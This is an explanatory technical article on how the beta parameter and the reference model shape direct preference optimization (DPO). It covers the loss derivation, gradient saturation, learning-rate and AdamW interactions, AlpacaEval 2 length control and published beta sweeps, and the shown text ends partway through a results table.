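# KL strength, the beta parameter and the reference model in direct preference optimization

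## What do beta and the reference model do in the DPO loss?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example contains a prompt, two responses and a label for the better one, and training raises the probability of the better response relative to the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first fit a separate reward model to the comparisons and then train the language model to produce responses that score highly under it. DPO replaces both steps with one loss function. It spread quickly. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists Zephyr, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 2 and 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models whose developers used DPO or a variant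 of it.

Besides the data, anyone who runs DPO has to choose a reference model and a positive number, beta (β). The reference model is a second language model that the loss compares with the model being trained. Beta is usually said to set how closely the trained model must stay to the reference. This correctly describes beta's role in the derivation of DPO, but it is less clear whether it also describes trained models, because the loss that people minimize looks rather different from the objective it is derived from.

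### The objective behind the loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l (w for "winning" and l for "losing"). Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual page for the DPO code in the open-source library TRL, gives a toy example in which the prompt is "The sky is", the chosen response is "blue" and the rejected one is "green". Real pairs are longer, and their labels are more debatable. Rafailov and colleagues used 170,000 dialogues from Anthropic, each ending with two model-written replies, one of them labeled as the reply a person preferred. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained on UltraFeedback, a set of about 64,000 pairs scored by GPT-4.

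The model that enters DPO has usually gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on demonstrations of good responses, so it is called the SFT model. During DPO, the model being trained is called the policy, written π_θ, where θ stands for its adjustable parameters. The policy is viewed as a probability distribution over whole responses to a prompt. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (the word pieces in which a model writes). This product is tiny, so calculations use its logarithm instead. A response of 50 tokens, each with a probability of about 37%, has a log-probability of about −50.

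The reference model, π_ref, is by default a frozen copy of the policy from before DPO began, usually the SFT model. The policy and the reference therefore start out identical.

The last two parts of the objective are the Bradley–Terry model and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The Bradley–Terry model converts hidden quality scores, called rewards, into choice probabilities. If response y has reward r(x, y), a judge prefers y_1 to y_2 with probability σ(r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average of log π_θ − log π_ref over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy produces text to which the reference assigns low probability.

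RLHF and DPO share one objective, to maximize

expected reward − β × KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref).

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the KL penalty. A learned reward is accurate only on text similar to its preference data, so a policy that moves far from such text can score higher while its real quality falls, which is called overoptimization. The penalty also preserves variety, since a policy that maximized reward alone would collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

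This objective has an exact solution for any reward function:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β).

The optimal policy reweights the reference model's probabilities according to reward. If the reference finds two responses equally likely and their rewards differ by 1, the optimal policy favours the better one by 1.2 to 1 with β = 5, by 2.7 to 1 with β = 1, and by about 22,000 to 1 with β = 0.1. A smaller β therefore allows a larger departure from the reference, which is why β is usually read as controlling that distance. But β sets the penalty per unit of divergence, not a limit on the total. Multiplying all rewards and β by ten leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so a value of β determines the distance only for a given reward scale.

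### How the loss follows

One could use the solution to compute π* from a reward model, except that the proportionality sign hides a sum over all possible responses, which nobody can evaluate. Rafailov and colleagues run the formula backwards. Solved for the reward, it becomes

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the partition function term, which depends only on the prompt, cancels. This gives the probability of a preference label in terms of the policy π*, with no reward model. DPO replaces π* with the trainable policy π_θ and maximizes the likelihood of the labels in the dataset.

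The loss is easiest to read through two log-probability gaps. The reference margin, Δ_ref, is log π_ref(y_w | x) − log π_ref(y_l | x): how strongly the reference already leans towards the chosen response. The policy has a gap of the same form. The margin Δ is the policy's gap minus the reference margin, and the loss on one pair is

L = −log σ(βΔ).

The implicit reward of a response, which appears in most papers and training logs, is β × (log π_θ − log π_ref), so βΔ is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues prove that for any β > 0, and any reference that gives every response a non-zero probability, log-ratios of this form can express every reward function, up to a constant for each prompt that cannot be determined from preferences. β and the reference therefore determine which policy goes with a given set of preferences, but in principle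 they don't limit which preferences the method can fit.

The margin Δ is measured relative to the reference model, so the implicit reward can rank a pair correctly while the policy still assigns the rejected response a higher probability. Suppose the reference model's log-probability for the rejected response is 10 higher than for the chosen one, and training reduces this difference to 5. Then Δ = 5 and the ranking is correct. Liu and colleagues stress this gap between what the loss optimizes and what the model will write.

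The loss contains no KL term. It takes four log-probabilities per pair, two from the policy and two from the reference, all for responses already in the dataset. The KL divergence is an average over responses that the policy generates, and standard DPO never generates any during training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the standard view that the constraint is "implicitly integrated" through the reference model. This view holds at the exact optimum of the derivation, but a finite run on finite data need not limit the KL at all. It helps to distinguish nominal KL strength, the constraint that β should impose according to the derivation, from realized KL, the divergence measured on the trained model's own samples.

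### One pair, three values of beta

Training follows the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as the margin changes. For one pair it is

∂L/∂Δ = −β σ(−βΔ).

The sign is negative because a wider margin lowers the loss. The size has two factors. The front factor β is constant, while σ(−βΔ) starts at one half and shrinks towards zero as the margin grows, so a pair that the policy already separates well has little further influence. The parameter update is this number times the direction that raises log π_θ(y_w | x) and lowers log π_θ(y_l | x). Since the reference is frozen, it has no part in the direction; it enters only through the shrinking factor. (The appendix of the original paper prints the gradient with the sign inside σ reversed. The version in its main text, which Lambert also derives, is the correct one.)

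The shrinking factor matters in practice. Rafailov and colleagues tried a cruder method that raised the probability of chosen responses and lowered that of rejected ones without this factor. Asked to summarize forum posts, the resulting model produced the word "when" dozens of times in a row.

In one example pair, both responses have a log-probability of −50 before training, so the reference margin is zero. After some training, the chosen response has a log-probability of −48 and the rejected one −53. The policy's margin is now 5, so Δ = 5. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, and βΔ = 0.5. The table gives the remaining values, along with results for two other values of β at the same log-probabilities.

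| β | βΔ | σ(βΔ), the implied probability that the chosen response wins | Loss | Gradient size at the start (Δ = 0) | Gradient size at Δ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.512 | 0.668 | 0.005 | 0.0049 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.474 | 0.05 | 0.038 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.0067 | 0.5 | 0.0067 |

The loss starts at log 2, about 0.693, whatever the value of β. With β = 1, a margin of 5 brings the loss close to zero and reduces the gradient to about 1% of its initial size. With β = 0.01, the same margin barely reduces the loss, and the gradient is still at 97% of its initial size. To reach an implied probability of 90%, the policy needs a margin of 2.2 with β = 1, 22 with β = 0.1 and 220 with β = 0.01. A large β in the loss therefore restrains the policy by making the gradient shrink at smaller margins.

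β also scales the size of the updates, as Kruzhilov (2026) points out in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*. In the column for Δ = 0, the initial gradient is a hundred times smaller at β = 0.01 than at β = 1.

Every number in the table would be the same if the margin of 5 had arisen differently, for example if the chosen response had fallen to −60 and the rejected one to −65. In practice, Lambert describes runs in which both responses lose probability and the rejected one loses more, and Hugging Face notes that DPO typically widens the margin by pushing the rejected response down.

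### What the original paper said about beta and the reference

Rafailov and colleagues use β to control deviation from the reference model, and a comment in their code describes it as a "temperature controlling strength of KL penalty". They set it to 0.1 by default and to 0.5 for summarizing Reddit posts.

The DPO paper's evidence on β comes mainly from one experiment, in which GPT-2-large, a small model even then, learned to continue the opening words of film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied both the preference labels and the true reward, so the researchers could measure the tradeoff between reward and KL exactly. They trained with β at 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5, and recorded the average reward and the realized KL every 100 steps. At every level of KL, DPO reached a higher reward than PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, even when PPO had access to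 the true reward. This is good evidence that DPO trades reward against divergence efficiently, but much weaker evidence of how much divergence a particular β will produce, because the reward-KL frontier pools runs with different β and checkpoints from different stages of training.

The researchers who introduced DPO say they "did not meaningfully tune" β on the larger tasks. In summarization, GPT-4 still preferred the DPO model's output to the human-written summary about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. The default of 0.1 therefore began as a value that worked without meaningful tuning, not as the best value found in a search.

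The DPO paper gives more definite advice about the reference model. Ideally, both responses in each pair are sampled from the reference model and then labelled by people. Most users start from a public dataset instead, and the paper advises them to use the SFT model that produced its responses as the reference. If that model is not available, the advice is to fine-tune a model on the chosen responses alone and use it as both the reference and the starting point. This is meant to reduce the mismatch between the unknown model that produced the data and the reference model in the loss. For the dialogue experiments, nobody had published an SFT model for the Anthropic data, so the researchers first trained Pythia-2.8B, an open base model, on the chosen replies. They accepted some mismatch in summarization, where the labelled summaries came from a different, though similarly trained, SFT model.

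Later descriptions of β differ somewhat. Lambert writes that β sets the KL distance explicitly and that DPO steps exactly to the corresponding solution, which is true of the derivation but optimistic about training. An older version of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* said that a higher β means less divergence from the initial policy. Another older version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* recommended values between 0.1 and 0.5 and added that the reference drops out as β approaches zero. This is true of the objective, but setting β to zero in the loss leaves the constant log 2, so the policy learns nothing. The current manual page defines β as the strength of the preference signal, without mentioning the KL.

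Kruzhilov interprets the β in the loss as the KL weight divided by the scale of the labelers' noise. The conventional derivation sets that scale to 1, but labelers may be noisier or more consistent than the Bradley–Terry formula assumes. On this view, β combines an assumption about how much divergence to tolerate with one about how far to trust the labels.

### AlpacaEval 2, the yardstick in many later experiments

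The sentiment experiment had a true reward to measure. General instruction-following has none, and many of the studies that vary β or the reference report a score on AlpacaEval 2 instead. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes this benchmark, in which the tested model and a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, answer the same fixed set of 805 instructions. A GPT-4 Turbo judge then compares the two answers to each instruction and outputs a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of those probabilities, so 50% means parity with the baseline.

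The judge favours long answers, which is a large flaw in the raw win rate. When Dubois and colleagues told the baseline model to be concise, its win rate fell from 50% to 22.9%, and when they asked for as much detail as possible, it rose to 64.3%. To correct for this, they fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict from which model wrote the answer, the difference in length between the two answers, and the difficulty of the instruction. They then set the length term to zero to get the length-controlled win rate, which estimates how the model would have done if its answers had been as long as the baseline's. With the same two prompts, the baseline's length-controlled win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%.

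Length control matters especially for DPO because models trained on preferences tend to write long answers. On the March 2024 leaderboard, it lowered the score of a Mistral model trained with DPO, whose answers averaged 28% longer than the baseline's, from 34.9% to 30.0%. It raised the score of Claude 3 Opus, whose answers were much shorter, from 29.0% to 40.4%.

Dubois and colleagues report that the corrected score has a rank correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous models, up from 0.94 for the raw win rate. That figure covers 38 models of very uneven quality. Models that are close together are harder to rank, and for 20 top models, LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) put the correlation at about 0.91. Length can still affect the corrected score. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model scored from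 23% to 29% depending on the length its instructions asked for. AlpacaEval's maintainers warn in *alpaca eval* that the judge may favour style over factual accuracy and that the instructions may not represent advanced use.

A difference of one or two points in win rate between two values of β is therefore weak evidence unless it recurs across models or benchmarks. Win rate also doesn't measure divergence. A model can gain on AlpacaEval 2 whether it stays near its reference or moves far from it, and distinguishing the two cases requires measuring the realized KL.

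## Does a smaller beta let the model move further from the reference?

Published work gives two opposite answers. The usual answer is that a smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) derives this from the formula for the optimal policy. *GAW-PO* (2026), which proposes a token-weighted variant of DPO, also links smaller values to larger deviations. *TrueBrief* (2026), on summarization with small models, describes the updates at low β as "more aggressive".

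He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) write nearly the opposite in *SP²DPO*. They say a larger β enforces stronger updates, while a smaller one gives "softer updates and tighter anchoring to the reference distribution". *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) also describes a larger β as higher "alignment pressure". Someone who wants a more cautious model would raise β on the earlier account and lower it on this one.

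With the optimizer and β values that most people use, the first account is probably right that a smaller β leaves the model further from the reference at the end of training. The second account is right about the first steps of training, and it can stay right for the whole run if β is very small and the optimizer doesn't compensate.

### How one formula supports both readings

The disagreement arises because β appears twice in the gradient on a pair, β σ(−βΔ). He et al. call the leading β "scale" and the factor σ(−βΔ) "saturation". A pair saturates when its margin Δ is wide enough for the gradient to become small.

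For a pair with a given positive margin Δ, the gradient grows with β until βΔ reaches about 1.28, where the implied probability that the chosen response wins is 78%, and shrinks as β increases further. This is why, in the earlier example pair with a margin of 5, the gradient was larger at β = 0.1 than at either 0.01 or 1. If the margin is negative, meaning the policy has moved the wrong way on the pair, a larger β always gives a larger gradient.

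Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, find the same pattern in SimPO, a method related to DPO that drops the reference model and divides each log-probability by response length. They argue that β is more than a scaling factor, because raising it strengthens the gradient on wrongly ordered pairs and weakens it on pairs the model already separates well. At a length-normalized gap of 0.5, the gradient is close to zero with β = 10 but not with β = 5.

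At the start of DPO every margin is zero, so a larger β gives every pair a larger gradient. Later, the gradients in a large-β run shrink toward zero while the margins in a small-β run are still changing. How far each run moves from the reference therefore depends on when training stops.

### The dead zone, the peak and the decline

Kruzhilov works out a stopping point. The gradient on a correctly ordered pair shrinks without ever reaching zero, so the loss on that pair has no finite minimum. In practice, progress ends when the remaining updates are lost in the noise between batches, when the learning rate has decayed, or when the run is over. Kruzhilov combines these limits into a single tolerance, τ, and treats a pair as finished when

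β σ(−βΔ) = τ.

Because σ(−βΔ) equals 1/(1 + e^(βΔ)), the condition becomes 1 + e^(βΔ) = β/τ. Solving for the margin gives

Δ* = (1/β) log(β/τ − 1).

This formula holds only when β > 2τ, where τ is the tolerance. The gradient is largest at the start, where it equals β/2, so if β/2 is at or below τ, training on the pair never makes progress. Kruzhilov calls the range β ≤ 2τ the dead zone.

Just above the dead zone, a larger β gives a larger final margin because the front factor keeps the gradient above the tolerance for longer. The margin peaks at about 0.278/τ when β ≈ 4.6τ. At this peak, βΔ* is 1.28, the value at which the two factors in the gradient balance. For larger β, saturation has the stronger effect, and the margin declines roughly as log(β/τ)/β.

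With τ = 0.0006, close to Kruzhilov's estimate from experiments, the dead zone ends at β = 0.0012 and the predicted margin peaks near β = 0.0028. At β = 0.001, the initial gradient is 0.0005, which is below the tolerance, so the predicted margin is zero, although the formula itself gives a negative number. At β = 0.002, β/τ − 1 is 2.33 and its logarithm is 0.847, which divided by β gives a predicted margin of 424. The same calculation gives 275 at β = 0.01 and 51 at β = 0.1.

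### A sweep with plain gradient descent

To test this, Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with about 4 billion parameters, on HelpSteer3, an NVIDIA dataset of about 36,000 usable training pairs labeled by people. Kruzhilov used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves the parameters by the learning rate times the gradient. The experiment kept the learning rate at 0.0002 and tried fourteen values of β from 0.0005 to 0.3, with one to five runs at each. Kruzhilov estimated realized KL from eight sampled responses to each of 256 held-out prompts.

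The table compares some of these measurements with the formula. They come from the epoch at which each run best separated the held-out pairs.

| β | Predicted margin (τ = 0.0006) | Measured mean margin | Realized KL per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0 | 16 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 28 | 0.35 |
| 0.002 | 424 | 122 | 0.83 |
| 0.0025 | 461 | 152 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 275 | 75 | 0.54 |
| 0.075 | 64 | 22 | 0.066 |
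| 0.1 | 51 | no run | no run |
| 0.3 | 21 | 12 | 0.010 |

A KL of 1 per token is a large change. It means the trained model typically gives the tokens it writes about 2.7 times the probability that the reference gives them.

As β decreases, realized KL rises and then falls, which is the pattern the formula predicts for the margin. Lowering β from 0.01 to 0.002 raises KL from 0.54 to 0.83, in line with the usual reading. Lowering it further to 0.001 reduces KL to 0.35, and at 0.0005 the model hardly moves. The run with β = 0.002 overtook the one with β = 0.01 in both gradient size and KL only after the third epoch, so in a shorter experiment the larger β would have appeared to move the model further.

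At the first logged step, the average gradient was proportional to β to within about 2% over a twentyfold range of β. This follows from the factor of β at the front of the gradient formula when all margins are zero, so the result is close to a check of arithmetic, but it does confirm that nothing else in the training code hides the effect.

The formula predicts the margins much less accurately than the shape. Around the peak, its predictions are about three times the measured averages. Kruzhilov attributes this to the formula describing one idealized pair, whereas the held-out pairs have widely spread margins. The term "dead zone" also overstates the effect, because the run with β = 0.001 ended up further from its reference than the run with β = 0.02, which had a KL of 0.29. Kruzhilov acknowledges that τ was estimated from the same sweep that the formula then fits, so the sweep supports the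 general shape but doesn't test a prediction made in advance.

For β above its value at the peak, the usual reading that a smaller β lets the model move further from the reference holds fairly well. Between β = 0.005 and 0.075, the product of β and the KL per token stays between 0.0042 and 0.0058, so halving β roughly doubles the divergence. Kruzhilov calls β "a poor knob" for the margin, which is true over the whole sweep, but β controls KL reasonably well within this fifteenfold range, at least in this setup.

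The work is a single-author preprint. Its models all have between 2.7 and 4 billion parameters, and nobody seems to have repeated the sweep on a large model. All the training used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. Full fine-tuning could move the peak or change its height.

### The learning rate and AdamW

With SGD, one step widens the margin of a pair by approximately

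η g² β σ(−βΔ),

where η is the learning rate and g measures how sensitive the margin is to the model's parameters. The learning rate and the front β enter as a product. Halving β therefore slows the start of training just as halving the learning rate would, and anyone who sweeps β at a fixed learning rate is sweeping both.

The dead zone also depends on the learning rate. If updates stop mattering once they change the margin by less than some fixed amount ε, then τ = ε/(ηg²). Doubling the learning rate halves τ from 0.0006 to 0.0003, which moves β = 0.001 out of the dead zone and gives it a predicted margin of 847. The shift would probably be smaller in a real run, because a higher learning rate also makes the updates noisier. Another of Kruzhilov's experiments, which trained Qwen2.5-3B on the Anthropic dialogues with a learning rate five times higher, provides some evidence for the shift.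 After a late surge in its gradients, the run with β = 0.001 separated held-out pairs better than the one with β = 0.01. The model and the data also differed, so the learning rate may not be the only cause.

Most people train language models with AdamW rather than SGD, and this removes most of the problem. AdamW divides each parameter's average gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. If β multiplies every gradient by 0.01, it multiplies both quantities by 0.01, and the factor cancels. It fails to cancel only when the gradients are so small that they are comparable to the constant (10⁻⁸ by default) that AdamW adds to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

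From training logs, Kruzhilov estimates the β at which this constant would halve the updates. At the start of training it was about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ for Qwen3-4B and about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ for Mamba-2, which has a different architecture. Both thresholds fell as the gradients grew. Experiments with Hugging Face's DPO code support these estimates. With AdamW on UltraFeedback, runs with β of 10⁻⁶ or less stayed close to the reference, while a run with β = 0.001 learned clearly. So AdamW has a dead zone too, but it lies far below the range from 0.01 to 0.2 where most users set β.

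With AdamW and ordinary values of β, saturation is the main effect left. With a smaller β, each pair keeps contributing to the update until it reaches a wider margin, as the usual reading predicts. This effect should level off once β is so small that hardly any pair saturates before the run ends. In the *GAW-PO* benchmark sweep, standard DPO did best near β = 0.02 and deteriorated sharply below that, which also suggests that a smaller β lets the model move further from the reference. Benchmark scores are indirect evidence about distance, but a model held close to its reference would be unlikely to deteriorate.

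Other loss functions can reverse the relation between β and step size. Identity preference optimization (IPO), for example, replaces DPO's logistic loss with the squared distance between the margin and a target of 1/(2β). Its gradient at the start of training is 1/β, so lowering β makes the first steps larger. A value of β that works for DPO may therefore not work for IPO.

### Why loss values can't be compared across beta

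The DPO loss depends on β and the margin only through their product. A margin of 100 with β = 0.01 and a margin of 50 with β = 0.02 both give a loss of 0.313, although the first policy's margin is twice as large. A loss curve therefore can't show how far a model has moved unless β is fixed.

In one comparison, Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback with SGD in two runs. One used β = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.001, and the other used β = 0.02 and a learning rate of 0.0005, so the product of β and the learning rate was the same. The run with the larger β had a lower loss early on, because equal margins reduce the loss more when β is larger. Its preference pairs then saturated sooner, and the other run caught up.

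The two validation losses, averaged over four repeats, never differed by more than about 0.005 from the first epoch to the sixth, and they ended at 0.521 and 0.522. The KL per token ended at 0.81 with β = 0.01 and 0.28 with β = 0.02, a ratio of 2.9, down from as high as 4.1 earlier in training.

The model that had moved further was also worse, and the loss didn't reflect this. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 48.6%, against 62.4% for the other model. On IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, it trailed by about 2 points. The AlpacaEval judge was Qwen2.5-14B instead of GPT-4 Turbo, so these win rates aren't comparable with those on the official leaderboard, but a gap of 14 points over four repeats is too large to dismiss as noise. Because the runs differ in both β and the learning rate, we can't tell which of the two caused the harm.

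The ratio of KL between runs with different β varied across experiments. On HelpSteer3, the KL differed about tenfold between β = 0.05 and β = 0.1, although the losses agreed to within 0.003. There was only one run at each setting, and both models stayed close to the reference. With Ministral-3B, the KL differed by a factor of 6 to 8. On the Anthropic dialogues, it differed by a factor of two to three. The loss curves there separated, which Kruzhilov attributes to noisier data and a larger difference in β.

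Choosing β by the lowest validation loss can favour the wrong run, because at small β the loss stays near log 2 however well the model separates the pairs. This biases the comparison towards larger β. To compare how well runs separate held-out pairs, Kruzhilov instead scores every run with the same β of 1, using the policy's own log-probability gap. Measuring distance from the reference requires sampling responses and measuring the KL.

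### The normalized loss

Kruzhilov also proposes a version of the loss without the front factor. It divides the DPO loss by β and subtracts a constant, so that training starts from zero:

L_norm = (1/β) log((1 + e^(−βΔ))/2).

The name, centered softplus, comes from the function log(1 + e^z), which is known as softplus. The gradient with respect to the margin is now −σ(−βΔ). It starts at one half for every β, and β only determines how quickly it fades. If training stops when this gradient falls to a tolerance τ below one half, the final margin is

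Δ* = (1/β) log((1 − τ)/τ),

which increases steadily as β gets smaller, with no dead zone and no peak.

For any positive β, dividing the loss by a constant and subtracting another constant doesn't change its optimum, so Kruzhilov claims no new optimum and no gain over DPO with a well-chosen learning rate. With SGD, a normalized run whose learning rate is β times the standard one should follow the standard run step for step, and the experiments come close to that. On UltraFeedback, the normalized versions of the two runs above had length-controlled win rates of 49.4% and 63.4%, within about one point of the originals. On HelpSteer3, eight paired runs gave 54.7% for standard DPO and 55.5% for the normalized loss, a difference well within chance. Kruzhilov notes that eight pairs are too few to establish that the losses are equivalent in practice.

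Normalizing the loss separates the choice of β from the choice of learning rate and makes the training loss easier to read. In an earlier single-run version of the UltraFeedback comparison, the standard loss curves overlapped, while the normalized losses ended at −17.5 for β = 0.01 and −9.0 for β = 0.02.

The new loss also has a sensible limit at β = 0, where the standard loss becomes a constant. The limit is −Δ/2, so each unit increase in the margin lowers the loss by the same amount. Kruzhilov tested this limit on HelpSteer3 with the Adam optimizer. The runs with β = 0 and β = 0.002 learned most aggressively and the run with β = 0.015 least. This fits the usual reading of β, since Adam-type optimizers make the standard loss behave much like the normalized one. The β = 0 run was also less stable, so Kruzhilov presents it as a limiting case and doesn't recommend it as a default.

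### KL weight or label noise?

The two readings also reflect two quantities that Kruzhilov finds combined in β, the weight of the KL penalty (λ) and the scale of the labelers' noise (s_a). A labeler picks a response with reward r_w over one with reward r_l with probability σ((r_w − r_l)/s_a). Labelers therefore nearly always pick the better response when s_a is small, but often pick the worse one when it is large.

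At the optimum the difference in reward equals λΔ. Substituting this into the labeler model gives a probability of σ((λ/s_a)Δ), so the β in the DPO loss is

β = λ/s_a.

Preference labels determine only the ratio of the KL weight to the noise scale. A KL weight of 0.1 with a noise scale of 1 produces exactly the same loss as a weight of 0.2 with a noise scale of 2. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), on adapting models to individual users, faces a similar ambiguity in inferring how much a user values different qualities, because multiplying all the weights and the choice temperature by the same number leaves every predicted choice unchanged. It removes the ambiguity by requiring the weights to sum to 1. DPO has no such requirement, so a change in β during a sweep could represent either a different tolerance for divergence or a different assumption about the labelers.

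*MixDPO* (2026) interprets β from the labeler side of this ratio, as the strength of a preference, and lets it vary across a population. On that view, it seems natural to raise β when the labels are trustworthy. Doing so should make the final margin on those pairs smaller, so it isn't simply stronger enforcement, although the first steps on them will be larger, at least with SGD. Suppose that labelers prefer one type of answer to another 90% of the time. If they are very consistent (high β), a small difference in quality is enough to explain that split, and the policy needs only a small shift to match it. If they are noisy (low β), the same split implies a large difference in quality, and the policy has to move further. This follows from the form of the loss, whatever the reason for choosing β.

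## How sensitive are results to beta, and which values work?

In published sweeps on chat models that use the SFT model as the reference, the best results mostly come from β between 0.01 and 0.04, below the common default of 0.1. A bad β can lower performance by more than DPO improves it. But the best value depends on the model, the preference data, the learning rate and the benchmark. The lower end of the useful range is also unclear, because the largest sweep tested nothing below 0.01.

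### The default of 0.1 and a sweep from 2024

Liu and colleagues report that Zephyr and Tülu 2, two open chat models from 2023, were both trained with β = 0.1, the default in the original DPO paper. In 2024 they tested that choice on the SFT models behind the two, one based on Mistral-7B and the other, Tülu-2-7B, on Llama-2-7B. They followed Zephyr's training recipe, with three epochs on UltraFeedback, and varied β. From each run they kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss and measured its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

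| β | Mistral-7B, win rate (%) | Tülu-2-7B, win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model, before DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | degenerate output |

Lowering β from 0.1 to the best value gained 2.2 points for Mistral and 1.1 for Tülu. Neither gain would mean much alone, because AlpacaEval 2 is so noisy at this scale. But Qwen2-1.5B, a smaller model, also did best at 0.02, scoring 5.89% against 4.75% at 0.1, and *GAW-PO*, in the sweep described earlier, found the best value for standard DPO near 0.02 too. The agreement on a value below 0.1 is more convincing than any single score. The Qwen2 results don't support a more precise estimate, because the score fell to 4.91% at 0.01 and rose to 5.52% at 0.005 before the model degenerated at 0.001.

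The drop at low beta is harder to dismiss. Tülu scored best at 0.02, did worse than its own SFT model at 0.01 and produced unusable text at 0.005. For a similar model, 0.02 is probably a better choice than 0.01, since Mistral scored only 0.2 points lower at 0.02 and Tülu avoided the collapse it had at 0.01.

The choice of β also reversed a comparison between methods. ORPO, which needs no reference model, had scored 14.7% on AlpacaEval 2 in a comparable setting. That was higher than the published Zephyr model's 13.42% with β = 0.1, but lower than the 16.25% that Liu and colleagues reached with β = 0.01. A paper that compares a new method with DPO at an untuned β of 0.1 may therefore overstate the improvement.

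### What a small beta did to rankings and tokens

To look for the cause of this sensitivity, Liu and colleagues first measured ranking accuracy, the share of validation pairs in which the chosen response scores higher than the rejected one. They computed it once with the implicit reward, which compares the policy with the reference model, and once with the policy's own log-probabilities.

| β | Mistral, implicit reward (%) | Mistral, policy (%) | Tülu, implicit reward (%) | Tülu, policy (%) |
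|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 50.0 | 43.5 | 50.0 | 43.9 |
| 0.1 | 71.8 | 49.5 | 77.3 | 46.2 |
| 0.05 | 74.4 | 51.3 | 77.8 | 48.3 |
| 0.02 | 74.6 | 54.4 | 76.6 | 53.6 |
| 0.01 | 75.1 | 60.5 | 75.8 | 60.5 |
| 0.005 | 76.6 | 70.4 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

At β = 0.1, the implicit reward ranks more than 70% of the pairs correctly, yet both policies still give the rejected response the higher probability in slightly more than half of them. The SFT models started out leaning the wrong way on most pairs. To reverse such a pair, training has to widen the margin by more than the reference's original preference for the rejected response, which happens more often when β is small. (The text of the paper calls the correlation between β and policy accuracy positive, but its own figures show accuracy rising as β falls.)

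Ranking more pairs correctly didn't reliably bring better answers. Mistral and Tülu both ranked the most pairs correctly at β = 0.005, but at that value Mistral's win rate had fallen to 12.36% and Tülu no longer wrote usable text.

The second diagnostic compares each token's probability under the trained Mistral models with its probability under the reference model. Most tokens lost some probability during DPO, and a small group changed far more than the rest. A smaller β enlarged that group. Among tokens that occurred at least 100 times, the end-of-sequence token, which ends a reply, lost the most probability. A token whose log-probability falls by 10 becomes about 22,000 times less likely, and Liu and colleagues suspect that changes this large destabilize the model.

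This would account for the longer outputs Liu and colleagues saw at small β, since a model that seldom produces the end token keeps writing. At β = 0.01, Mistral's answers were about 75% longer than those of its SFT model. The evidence for the suspected cause is correlational. Holding the end token's probability near the reference model's while lowering β would test it more directly, but they report no such experiment. The result does show that a constraint on whole responses can still let the probabilities of individual tokens change enormously.

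### Tuning beta together with the learning rate

The 2024 sweep changed β within one fixed recipe. Because β and the learning rate interact, the best β values it found might hold only for that recipe. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) varied both at once in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, as part of a project that used nearly 12,000 GPU-hours.

They fine-tuned the base versions of Qwen3 at five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on Dolci-Instruct-SFT, a large public set of demonstrations from the team behind the open OLMo models. They then ran DPO with AdamW for one epoch on about 259,000 preference pairs from the same team. For every model, they tried all nine combinations of three learning rates (1e-6, 2e-6 and 4e-6) and three β values (0.01, 0.02 and 0.04). For most sizes, they also tried extra settings where the first results looked promising.

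The researchers scored the models on eleven benchmarks. Four of them, including AlpacaEval 2 and an Elo rating, use an AI judge to measure chat quality. A 400-point Elo lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a direct comparison. The other seven, which the researchers call static, have fixed answers or rules that a program can check, such as school mathematics and commonsense questions.

For Qwen3-4B, the best and worst of 16 settings were about 295 Elo points apart, which means the better model would win about 84.5% of direct comparisons. The best setting improved on the SFT model by 176 points, so the worst left the model well below where it was before DPO.

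The 16 settings combine four learning rates, from 1 to 8 millionths, with four β values, from 0.01 to 0.08. Both vary eightfold, so either could account for most of the 295 points. The best settings at each size suggest that the learning rate needs more attention. The table gives the learning rate in millionths, followed by β.

| Qwen3 size | Best on all benchmarks | Best on chat | Best on static benchmarks |
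|---|---|---|---|
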